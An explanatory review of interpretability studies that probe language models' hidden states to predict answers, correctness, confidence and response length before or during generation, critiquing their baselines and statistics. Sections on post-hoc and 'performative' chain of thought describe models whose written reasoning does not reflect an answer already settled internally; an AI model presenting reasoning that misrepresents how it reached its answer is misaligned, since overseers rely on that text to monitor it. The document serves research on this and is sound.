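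The explanation is meant to stop a probe from succeeding just by predicting the first token, but it doesn't make the question harder. While processing the prompt, a model can probably work out that people are found in populated areas, and it would give the same letter without explaining first. The prompt-end state may therefore already contain the answer, and a probe can then predict the letter without any information about the explanation.

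One baseline is to make the model answer each question without an explanation and use this direct answer to predict the answer it gives after an explanation. Suppose the two answers match on 90% of questions. A probe that only detects the direct answer will then score about 0.90. The other 10% of questions, where writing the explanation changes the answer, are the informative ones. If the probe predicts the changed answer on those, the hidden state at the end of the prompt must contain some information about the answer the explanation will produce.

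### When the explanation matters

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared tasks where explanations help and tasks where they don't. They used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of question, each with two possible answers. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the hidden state at the final colon.

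The probe is simpler than a fitted linear probe. Its direction is the average hidden state before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no" answer, and the score for a new prompt is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and this direction. The researchers shuffled which answer was A and which was B, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning rather than its letter. The table averages their results over the five models.

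| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, explanations barely change the models' accuracy, and probes can predict the answer almost perfectly before the explanation starts. The probes must also be predicting many of the wrong answers, since Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, yet its probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988.

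The probes do much worse on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers while writing, which is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Explanations help almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes still predict the answers quite well. On logical deduction, explanations didn't help Gemma 2 2B at all, yet its probe had the lowest AUROC, 0.688. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from explanations, and its probe had the highest, 0.878. The researchers sampled the answers, so the probes may do worse partly because a weak model's answers vary unpredictably from one run to the next.

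They also replaced the explanations in correct responses with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But when they replaced the explanation with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism questions. An answer can therefore be predictable from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and still depend on what the model writes after that.

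When Cox and colleagues projected a probe's direction onto the model's vocabulary, they got general words, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They don't think their probes detect something like "my answer is A". The state seems to contain a judgement about the statement in the prompt, from which the answer follows, rather than a plan for the response.

### Accuracy in the middle of the response

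Dong and colleagues make a stronger claim about planning, based on how probe accuracy changes during the response. Accuracy starts high, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. For stories, the measurements stop just before the animal appears.

The researchers propose that responses have three phases. The model starts with an overview of the whole response, then generates more locally, token by token, and finally the accumulated text makes the attribute clearer. In the story about the car named Dependable, only nine words come before "parrot", so all three phases would have to occur within half a sentence.

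A simpler explanation is that the probes fit the middle poorly. The researchers reused the probes from the main experiment for this test. If most of the truncated responses in the training data stopped close to the animal, the probes were trained on both ends of the curve and little in between. Accuracy would then fall in the middle even if the states there contained just as much information in a different form. The rise at the end can also be explained without a plan, since few animals fit after "a chatty".

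Even if the states in the middle do contain less information about the animal, the model may still have access to its plan. If the prompt-end state contained "parrot", the model can still attend to that state when it reaches "highway". Training a separate probe for each position would show whether the dip is real, but not whether the model has stopped using the prompt-end state.

### Choosing an option before its letter

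To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and then produce its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when each becomes readable from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, which answered without explanation. They trained linear probes on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, at the tokens between the last option and the model's answer. These tokens are the line break that ends the list and those of "Answer: (".

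The winning option was readable in the middle layers at the line break, but only in the late layers at the answer tokens.

In ordinary questions, the second option is always B, so such a probe could be detecting either the option's position or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore reassigned the letters without moving the options or retraining the probes. For example, if the first option, "white", was correct and now had the letter C, the probe at the line break still indicated the first option, while the probe at the last answer token indicated C. The models apparently selected an option by its content or position before retrieving its letter.

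The options in Dong and colleagues' prompts seem to be in the usual order, so their probes can't distinguish between the two stages. A probe that predicts "B" at the end of the prompt may only be detecting that the second option fits the question best.

Wong and colleagues then used activation patching to test which of these signals affect the output. They measured its effect as

(ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

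where ℓ is the logit of the original answer's letter in the patched run, in a run with a modified prompt, and in the original run. A value of 0 means that patching had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original logit. Patching the part of the state that the probe uses had almost no effect at the line break but a strong one at the last token before the letter. The winning option was therefore readable at a point where this part of the state didn't control the answer.

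Another probe, at the line break after each option, detects whether that option is correct, and this signal did affect the answer. The researchers swapped the letters of two options and patched only this probe's direction. Patching between options with the same letter gave values of 0.87 for Llama and 0.45 for Qwen, while patching between options with the same text gave almost 0.

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses a signal for correctness, but not for their suggestion that this signal is tied to the letter. We would expect the same result if the signal only meant "this option is right". Copying it from "white" to "white" would change nothing, because "white" is the right option in both prompts. Copying it to "grey", which now has the original letter, would make the wrong option look right.

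These results come from two fairly small models and one prompt format. Wong and colleagues note that models may work differently when they have to explain their answers.

### Easy and hard questions in reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer explanations, so researchers can track how well the final answer can be predicted over thousands of tokens. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) for DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, cutting off the reasoning and forcing the model to answer at once, and giving the text so far to another language model, which was asked to name an answer only if the text pointed to one.

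On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. One question was about the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident in option B right after the prompt, but R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

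On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the text reader rose. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

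Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing although its internal states already indicate a confident answer. The term seems a bit strong, since the model may still be using the extra text to check its answer. In another of their examples, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option before step 38, when the model identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the earlier answer.

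On average, though, stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens (the figure in the paper's abstract is up to 30%), so some of the reasoning on the hard questions was unnecessary too.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of probe. A linear probe, trained to work on the state of any single token, predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux with 31.9% accuracy. The main experiments used an attention probe, which combines the states of all tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. It reached 88.0%, while the same probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, about chance.

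This result is compatible with the success of linear probes at the end of a prompt, because a probe like Cox and colleagues' always uses the same position, whereas this linear probe had to work at every position. The linear probe's failure makes the simpler explanation for Dong and colleagues' dip more plausible, because a probe on the current token can miss information that exists elsewhere in the text so far. The attention probe can keep using the prompt's states throughout the reasoning, so its high accuracy at a given token doesn't show that the token's own state contains the answer.

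### Answers worked out during the reasoning

An earlier study used problems whose intermediate results are easy to track. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models small arithmetic problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models wrote out the steps, including B = 5 and then A = 1 + 5, before concluding that A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable to predict which digit the variable would have. This avoids using one probe at positions it doesn't fit.

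In the paper's first version, probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the value of B with 99.7% accuracy before the model started responding, but predicted A with only 54.7% accuracy. Accuracy for A passed 90% only after the model had written B = 5. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve simple parts of a problem before they start writing and calculate the rest as they write.

A later version reached a different conclusion about the simple parts. It tested the probes on expressions absent from their training data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "2 + 3" goes with 5. On a slightly longer kind of problem, accuracy before the response was 47.7% for a value that takes one addition and 17.2% for one that takes two. In the first version, Qwen2.5-7B's probes had reached 99.2% and 46.0% on this kind of problem. The probes, although linear, were therefore probably doing some of the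 calculation that the model had seemed to do in advance.

Prediction partly succeeds in both versions. With ten digits, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 47.7% would count as planning under Dong and colleagues' definition. But the model is far from having a finished answer before it starts writing.

The patching results in the later version also suggest that the model calculates the answer during the response. Replacing the hidden states of the written steps with those from another problem often changed the final answer to match that problem, while replacing those of the original question had little effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, each result depended mainly on the last equation that contained the necessary information. In the first version, the researchers changed B in the question's hidden states but forced the model to keep its original written steps, and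 the final answer always matched those steps.

The main difference between these cases is whether the model can find the answer in one pass over the prompt. It often can when the question requires recalling a fact or judging whether a sentence is plausible. When one calculation depends on the result of another, it helps to write the intermediate result down. Kudo and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that answers in earlier studies could often be read in advance because the questions required only factual or commonsense knowledge. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for R1 was accurate early in the reasoning, while the probe for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance.

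Stories are different because no animal is the correct answer. The model could plan a parrot before it writes anything, or it could choose one only when it reaches "a chatty". A probe could beat chance in either case, because the opening makes some animals more likely from the start. It would be evidence of a plan if the choice of animal affected the words before it, as a planned rhyme affects the line leading up to it. If the model had planned a parrot, changing that plan to a frog at the end of the prompt should also change what it writes about the highway.

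## Predicting whether the answer will be correct, and other behaviour

Dong and colleagues use the term "answer confidence" for correctness, but confidence and correctness can differ. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports two examples from Mistral-7B, found with a probe for correctness. When asked for the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, the model answered 1892 instead of 1882, although its hidden state at the end of the question resembled those that usually come before correct answers. For the actor Jim Carter, it gave the correct year, 1948, from a state that resembled those before wrong answers.

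A model's confidence could mean the probability it assigns to its answer, how often it repeats the answer when run again, or the percentage it outputs when asked how confident it is. All three can be high for a wrong answer. Since the model has no answer key, a probe can predict correctness only from related information in the hidden state, such as how familiar the subject is or how hard the question looks.

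### Exam questions and factual claims

Dong and colleagues' two behaviour tasks were correctness (MedMCQA and ARC-Challenge) and factual consistency (CREAK and FEVER). In both tasks, probes for chat and base models scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing, including when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

A probe can score above 0.5 by detecting the subject of a question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 anatomy questions correctly, but only 40 of 100 pharmacology questions. A probe that predicts "correct" for anatomy and "incorrect" for pharmacology identifies 80 of the 120 correct answers and 60 of the 80 incorrect ones. On balanced data it scores 0.71, although it can't predict which anatomy questions the model will get wrong.

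The same numbers apply to factual consistency. If a model agrees with 80 of 100 true claims and 60 of 100 false ones, a probe that only detects whether the claim is true also scores 0.71. The wording of the claims may help the probe detect this. For example, FEVER's claims are altered sentences from Wikipedia, and the alterations may leave traces that a text classifier could find. Dong and colleagues don't report such a classifier for either task.

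Ashok and May, by contrast, found that linear probes did barely better than chance at predicting whether a model would answer incorrectly on multiple-choice datasets including MedMCQA and ARC. They suggest that a probe can't detect a property that the model itself can't identify without outside knowledge.

Their setup also made the task harder, because they reduced every question to two options, so a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model knows the answer to 60% of questions and guesses on the rest, a perfect detector of what it knows would have an AUROC of 0.875, because half of the guesses count as correct. Guessing therefore limits the AUROC, but not by enough to explain a result near chance. Dong and colleagues used MLP probes, searched over all layers and included states from the middle of responses, and any of these choices may have helped.

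### A direction for correctness

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided lucky guesses by using open-ended questions. Like Cox and colleagues, they use a difference between two averages as the probe. The correctness direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average hidden state before correct answers and μ₀ the average before incorrect ones. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

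where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are (3, 1) and (−1, −2), then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (1, −0.5). A question with the state (2, 1) scores (1 × 4 + 1.5 × 3)/5 = 1.7, on the side of correct answers. One with the state (0, −1) scores −1.1.

They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model, they calculated the direction from TriviaQA, at a layer chosen on 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions. They then applied that direction unchanged to five other datasets, which ask for a city's country, a notable person's birth year, the winner of an Olympic event, the result of a simple calculation, or the solution to a GSM8K problem.

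They compared this probe with two classifiers whose only input is an embedding of the question's text, a vector of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model. One classifier is linear, and the other combines many decision trees. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text, linear | Text, trees | Stated confidence |
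|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Simple calculations | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, the decision trees beat the correctness direction for all six models. One can therefore predict correctness on familiar kinds of question quite well without the model's hidden states. The paper leaves the trees out of its main comparison because they do worse on most of the other datasets.

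Apart from on GSM8K, the direction does much better than the text classifiers on new kinds of question, with two exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence was a better guide on simple calculations (0.913 against 0.835), and the linear text classifier was better for Qwen2.5-7B on Olympic medals (0.622 against 0.586). About 160 TriviaQA questions were enough to find a direction that gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

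Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that the question's text lacks. But at least for people and cities, the results are also compatible with the simpler explanation that the direction measures how famous the subject is. The correct answers with the highest scores for Mistral-7B were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that measures fame would predict success for any language model, so, as with response length, one could test this explanation by predicting one model's results from another model's hidden states.

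The direction might also partly rely on a shortcut based on the answer's first token. Some models answered "I don't know", which the researchers counted as incorrect, and these questions had lower scores than others the models got wrong. The probability of the first answer token would therefore be a natural baseline, but the paper doesn't include it.

### Why the direction fails on maths problems

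*No Answer Needed* interprets the failure on GSM8K as a sign that factual recall and mathematical reasoning have different correctness signals. But the models it tested solved only 10.7 to 44.3% of the problems, while a Qwen model with just 1.5 billion parameters solved 68.7% in a study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The prompts in *No Answer Needed* probably led the models to answer without writing out the calculation, so the failure may be weak evidence about ordinary mathematical reasoning.

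The hidden states do contain some information about whether a model will answer GSM8K questions correctly. A direction calculated from GSM8K itself predicted correctness with 65 to 67% accuracy for all six models, while the TriviaQA direction was about 50% accurate. These accuracies seem to give both classes equal weight, so 50% is chance. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that each partly captures clues specific to its dataset.

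Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models respond freely and compared linear probes for correctness at the end of the question and at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. AUROC was higher at the answer token. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B and from 0.77 to 0.83 for Llama-3-8B. On maths problems, it rose from 0.72 to 0.92 and from 0.72 to 0.95, respectively.

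The hidden states at the end of the question therefore contain most of the available information about correctness on trivia, but much less on maths. This makes sense if the models recall facts while processing the question but make many of their mathematical mistakes while generating the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects a model's general ability to answer the question. Their probes at the answer token transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, which again suggests that there is no single direction for correctness.

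### Success and difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on maths and programming problems, and predicted several measures of success. If the right answer is 12 and five sampled responses give 12, 12, 12, 7 and 15, the success rate is 0.6 and the majority vote is correct. Another measure is whether the single response produced by greedy decoding is correct. They chose the layer, token position and regularisation strength on validation data, and used the test data only once.

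A linear probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote would be correct with an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH and 0.78 on GSM8K. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.76 and 0.57, and one based on the number of words in the question reached 0.68 and 0.59. Surface features alone can therefore achieve most of the probe's advantage over chance on MATH, probably because the wording reveals a problem's topic and level. The hidden states add more on GSM8K, where the problems are more alike. On programming problems, the best score was 0.91 for a probe and 0.86 for word frequencies.

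The signal transfers better within mathematics than from trivia to mathematics. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH results had an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, but the same transfer gave only 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

Difficulty is the hardest clue to rule out. A probe that only ranks problems by how hard they are for students will still predict a model's success to some extent. On E2H-AMC, linear probes predicted the students' difficulty scores with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Predictions from word frequencies had correlations of 0.25 to 0.47 with the success rates.

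Part of this gap may come from noise in the success rates. Each of GPT-OSS-20B's rates is an average over five responses, so it can take only six values, and many problems tie at the highest. The students' scores come from far more attempts.

The success probes seem to detect more than how hard a problem is for humans. At all three effort settings, they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did. As effort rose, the correlation between predicted failure and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. But problems that students find easy may be hard for most language models, and a probe could detect this difficulty shared across models.

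### Success at high reasoning effort

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that success becomes harder to predict when a model reasons for longer. They trained linear probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote on maths problems would be correct, and the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high. An MLP probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so they suggest that the hidden states still contain the information but no longer encode it linearly.

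The results for each dataset, all for linear probes, don't support such a general conclusion:

| Dataset | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| E2H-AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average, and its test set has only 30 problems. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of them. The AUROC therefore depends on how the probe ranks two failures against 28 successes, and using a different layer or different training data could easily change it.

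At high effort, the MLP probe's AUROC on AIME was 0.858, far above the linear probe's 0.375, but this apparent recovery depends on the same two failures. On MATH and GSM8K, the MLP probe's AUROCs were 0.823 and 0.610, both lower than the linear probe's. MLP probes were also worse at predicting success rates on E2H-AMC at high effort, with a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.40 for linear probes. These results provide little evidence that nonlinear probes recover the lost information.

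The decline on E2H-AMC is more reliable because the test set has 2,975 problems. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on these problems rose from 60.3% at low effort to 83.7% at high effort. Extra reasoning may solve the problems whose difficulty is obvious from the prompt, so that the remaining failures depend more on mistakes made during the reasoning, although we would then expect a similar decline on MATH, and there is none.

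Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, instead make their prediction after the reasoning. They fine-tune a copy of the reasoning model to read one complete run and predict how often further runs will give the same answer, which is a kind of confidence. Predictions got worse when they removed the reasoning and kept only the prompt and answer, so the reasoning contains useful information about the model's consistency.

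### Calibration

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks questions. A system that has to decide whether to trust an answer also needs accurate probabilities. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the model is correct. For example, the model should correctly answer about 90% of the questions to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9.

| Probe's probability | Questions | Correct answers | Correct answers if calibrated |
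|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 50 |

The probe in this invented example separates easier from harder questions, but both probabilities are 0.2 too high. If a system accepted 100 answers that the probe rated at 0.9, 30 would be wrong instead of the predicted 10.

Platt scaling, which Lugoloobi and colleagues use, corrects such errors by converting the probe's raw score s into

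1 / (1 + exp(−(a s + b)))

with a and b fitted on separate labelled data. In the example, the raw scores behind 0.9 and 0.5 are 2.2 and 0. With a = 0.77 and b = −0.85, the new probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The order of the questions stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

This correction may not hold for new kinds of question. On the cities dataset, the TriviaQA direction ranked Ministral-8B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.840. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used the TriviaQA threshold to separate correct from incorrect answers, accuracy was 50.0%, which is chance. The threshold must have put nearly all of the questions in the same class. A direction and threshold calculated from the cities data reached 77.4% accuracy.

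### Choosing between models

Calibrated probabilities make it possible to send each question to a suitable model. For a question x, Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the model i with the highest value of

pᵢ(x) − λcᵢ

where pᵢ(x) is the predicted probability that the model will succeed, cᵢ is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1, an expensive one costs 1, and λ is 0.1. If their chances on an easy question are 0.90 and 0.95, the values are 0.89 and 0.85, so the cheap model gets the question. If their chances on a hard question are 0.30 and 0.80, the values are 0.29 and 0.70, and the expensive model gets it.

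They applied this to two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. On MATH, always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, including the cost of having every candidate process every question.

This saving of nearly 70% is less impressive next to the medium effort setting, which reached 91.4% for $11.78 without a router. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone matched the router's best accuracy of 94.5% at a slightly lower cost. Routing helped more on AIME 2025, where it matched high effort's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74, while medium effort reached only 83.3%. But that test has 30 problems, and the researchers compared several values of λ on it, whereas a working system would have to choose λ beforehand.

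### Probes that can abstain

Ashok and May use a probe's prediction only when its highest class probability reaches a threshold. They look for the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions at or above it are right on validation data. Suppose a probe makes eleven predictions on validation data. The nine with the highest probabilities are right, and the other two, at 0.70 and 0.65, are wrong. A threshold of 0.70 qualifies because nine of the ten predictions at or above it are right. A threshold of 0.65 doesn't, because it includes all eleven predictions and only nine are right. On a new prompt, they use the probe's prediction if its probability is at least 0.70, and otherwise the model generates its response as usual. If no threshold qualifies, they never use the probe's predictions.

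They describe the method as conformal prediction, a family of techniques with provable guarantees about errors. But the standard guarantee is for all prompts together and doesn't cover accuracy on just the prompts where a probe is confident. In one of their tasks, accuracy on these prompts was as low as 84%.

Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained such probes to warn of several behaviours before the model starts to respond:

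| Behaviour | How often the probe made a prediction | Accuracy of these predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question | over 15% and 44% of prompts on two datasets | over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | over 83% | over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, never on a third | at least 84% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | typically about 4% | high |

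The refusal probe's high coverage is probably due to clues in the prompt. The model was instructed to refuse malicious requests, and the prompts came from a dataset of malicious and harmless requests. A probe that recognises malicious requests would therefore predict most refusals, as would many text classifiers. The informative cases are malicious requests that the model fulfils and harmless ones that it refuses.

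Format failures are more interesting because every prompt in a task asks for the same format. They were easier to predict when the answer had to have exactly three numbered points than when it had to be JSON. Clues in the question could still help the prediction, since some questions may naturally lead to longer lists.

Ashok and May measured low confidence both by the model's statement that it was confident or unsure and by the perplexity of its answer, which is higher when the model gives its tokens lower probabilities. For perplexity, they kept only the top and bottom quarters of the answers. Even without the unclear cases, the probes rarely made a prediction. Correctness probes, by contrast, succeeded on trivia, which is another reason to treat correctness and confidence as separate attributes.

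### Skipping the explanation

Ashok and May also used the probes to save computation. Their model classifies a text by writing an explanation and then a label. If the probe is confident about the label, the system outputs that label and skips the explanation.

Across 27 datasets for multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact-checking, this reduced the number of forward passes (roughly the number of tokens the model has to generate) by 65% on average and by at least 4.7%. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and fell by at most 1.34 points.

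Accuracy can rise because the probe learns to predict the model's label, not the correct one. Most of these tasks have only two classes, so when the model's label is wrong and the probe fails to predict it, the probe outputs the correct label. Ashok and May found that the probe made mistakes more often on examples that the model got wrong.

The comparison leaves out the simplest way to save tokens, asking the model for a label without an explanation. Cox and colleagues found that explanations hardly change accuracy on some easy tasks, and sentiment classification may well be such a task. If so, asking for only the label would save nearly as much computation without a probe.

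In a separate test on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, the researchers trained and calibrated each probe on other datasets for the same task. The average saving was 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. These figures cover only two of the five tasks, so the savings aren't directly comparable, but probes that are too confident on unfamiliar data should produce a larger saving and more errors.

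Ashok and May also report that the probes are less accurate when the model writes more, but the correlation between output length and probe accuracy was only −0.061, so length explains less than half a percent of the variation. A longer explanation gives the model more opportunities to change direction after the prompt, and harder questions probably lead to longer explanations. Ashok and May didn't separate length from difficulty, which they could have done by comparing short and long explanations of equally difficult questions.

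## How layer depth and model size affect what a probe can read

A model with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states at the end of a prompt, one after each layer. A probe may work well on some of them and fail on others. Researchers measure this with a layer sweep, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and store the hidden state after each layer.
2. Train a separate probe for each layer, always with the same prompts and labels.
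3. Score all the probes on the same test prompts.
4. Plot the scores against the layer number.

Only the layer changes between probes, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between layers, apart from random variation.

Some sweeps also include layer 0, the token's vector from the lookup table. If every prompt ends with the same token, a probe on this layer can do no better than a constant prediction. The curve for the end of the prompt therefore starts at the baseline for every attribute, even one as simple as the prompt's topic, and can rise only at later layers.

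### Comparing models of different depth

Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, but only a fifth of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80. Researchers therefore often compare models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. This comparison assumes that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, which may not be true.

Scores also differ between models, and one can remove this difference by rescaling each model's curve. A common formula is

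(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s is the score at a layer, and s_min and s_max are the model's lowest and highest scores. Every curve then runs from 0 to 1, which can make tiny differences look large. Suppose one model scores 0.60, 0.62 and 0.61 in its early, middle and late layers, and another scores 0.30, 0.80 and 0.55. After rescaling, both have the curve 0, 1, 0.5. The second model has a real peak in the middle, while the first is almost flat.

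### Three patterns in eight models

Dong and colleagues ran a layer sweep for all six of their attributes on the four chat models and four base models from their main experiments. They chose the best hidden size for the MLP probe separately at each layer, and found a different pattern for each kind of attribute:

- Structure attributes (length and number of steps) were hard to predict from early layers. The scores peaked in the middle layers and partly declined in the final ones.
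- Content attributes (the story's animal and the multiple-choice answer) peaked in later layers. In some models the scores rose gradually, and in others they jumped late.
- Behaviour attributes (correctness and factual consistency) had nearly the same scores at all layers except the first few.

The paper plots the absolute scores as colours, with a normalised curve on top for each model, and doesn't print the numbers. A difference of 0.02 is practically invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1, but it can look like a clear peak on the normalised curve. The decline in scores for structure attributes in the final layers may therefore be small.

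Dong and colleagues interpret the patterns as a hierarchy of planning, in which the model encodes basic behavioural properties in early layers and develops more complex decisions in later ones. They also argue that planning must come from learned computation rather than "simple statistical correlations", because the scores rise through successive layers.

When a probe reads the last token of the prompt, accuracy that rises with layer depth doesn't show whether the probe has found a plan for the response or a crude clue, such as the word "essay" in the prompt. Information about earlier words can reach the last token only through attention, so a probe that relies on the clue would also fail at layer 0 and succeed at later layers. The rise shows only that the model has moved information to the last token.

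Content attributes may peak in late layers partly because the researchers used states from the middle of responses, some just a few tokens before the animal or the answer. The final layers prepare the next token, so they would be expected to hold information about a word that is about to appear. Pal and colleagues also found that the immediate next token was easiest to predict from the last layer. A layer sweep using only prompt-end states would show whether the late peak remains.

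### Why behaviour attributes may be readable early

If a probe's score plateaus in early layers, the probe may be detecting a simple property of the question, such as its subject. Later layers need not improve the score once the probe can read the subject. If the probe relied on the model's attempt to find the answer, the score should keep rising through the layers where the model makes that attempt.

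Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some evidence of such a rise on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They tested how well correctness could be predicted from every second layer of their smaller models and every fourth layer of their larger ones. Predictions from early layers were poor, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. So two studies of correctness disagree about how early it becomes readable.

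This may be because Dong and colleagues used medical and science exams, where a question's subject or style may reveal a lot about its difficulty. For trivia, the model may first have to recognise a person or place, which takes more layers. The probes also differ, and an MLP can extract information from early layers that a difference between two averages misses.

A flat curve can also mean that the probe is weak at every layer. If its best score is 0.60 and guessing gives 0.50, the score has little room to vary between layers. To distinguish these explanations, one could train a classifier on the words of the question and plot its score as a horizontal line. If the flat curve lay on this line, the hidden states would add nothing to the prediction beyond what the wording provides.

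### Length in a model trained to follow length instructions

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used a layer sweep to study a model that they had trained to write responses of a requested length. The training rewards a response according to

max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

where L is its number of words and c is the requested number. A response of 240 words to a request for 300 therefore gets 0.8. The model also practises counting the words in its own responses.

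The sweep compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers: the original, one trained only with the reward, and one trained with both methods. Linear probes predict the response's actual length from the hidden state at the first or last generated token. At the first token, the correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10 in all three versions. At the last token, where the final length is the length so far, the correlation was already high at layer 2.

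Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs its deeper layers to plan a length but can track the current length in shallow ones. A simpler explanation is that the rise at layer 10 may only mark the point at which the requested length reaches the position that the probe uses. The prompts come from a benchmark of length instructions, with targets between 128 and 512 words, so a probe can predict the length from the requested number.

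The same explanation applies to their finding that the fully trained model had the highest correlation at the first token. On the whole benchmark, the average deviation from the requested length was 31% for the original model, 17% with the reward alone and 11% with both methods. A probe that reads only the requested length would therefore predict the trained model's lengths better, even if training hadn't changed the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The researchers could have checked this by reporting how strongly the requested and actual lengths correlate.

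The sweep also used only 100 prompts. With a sample that small, the correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 0.1 by chance. This noise hardly matters for a sharp rise, but it makes small differences between layers or versions of the model unreliable.

### Where the other sweeps agree

The table compares the layer findings for attributes related to length and for correctness.

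| Study | Attribute | Model | Position | Probe | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
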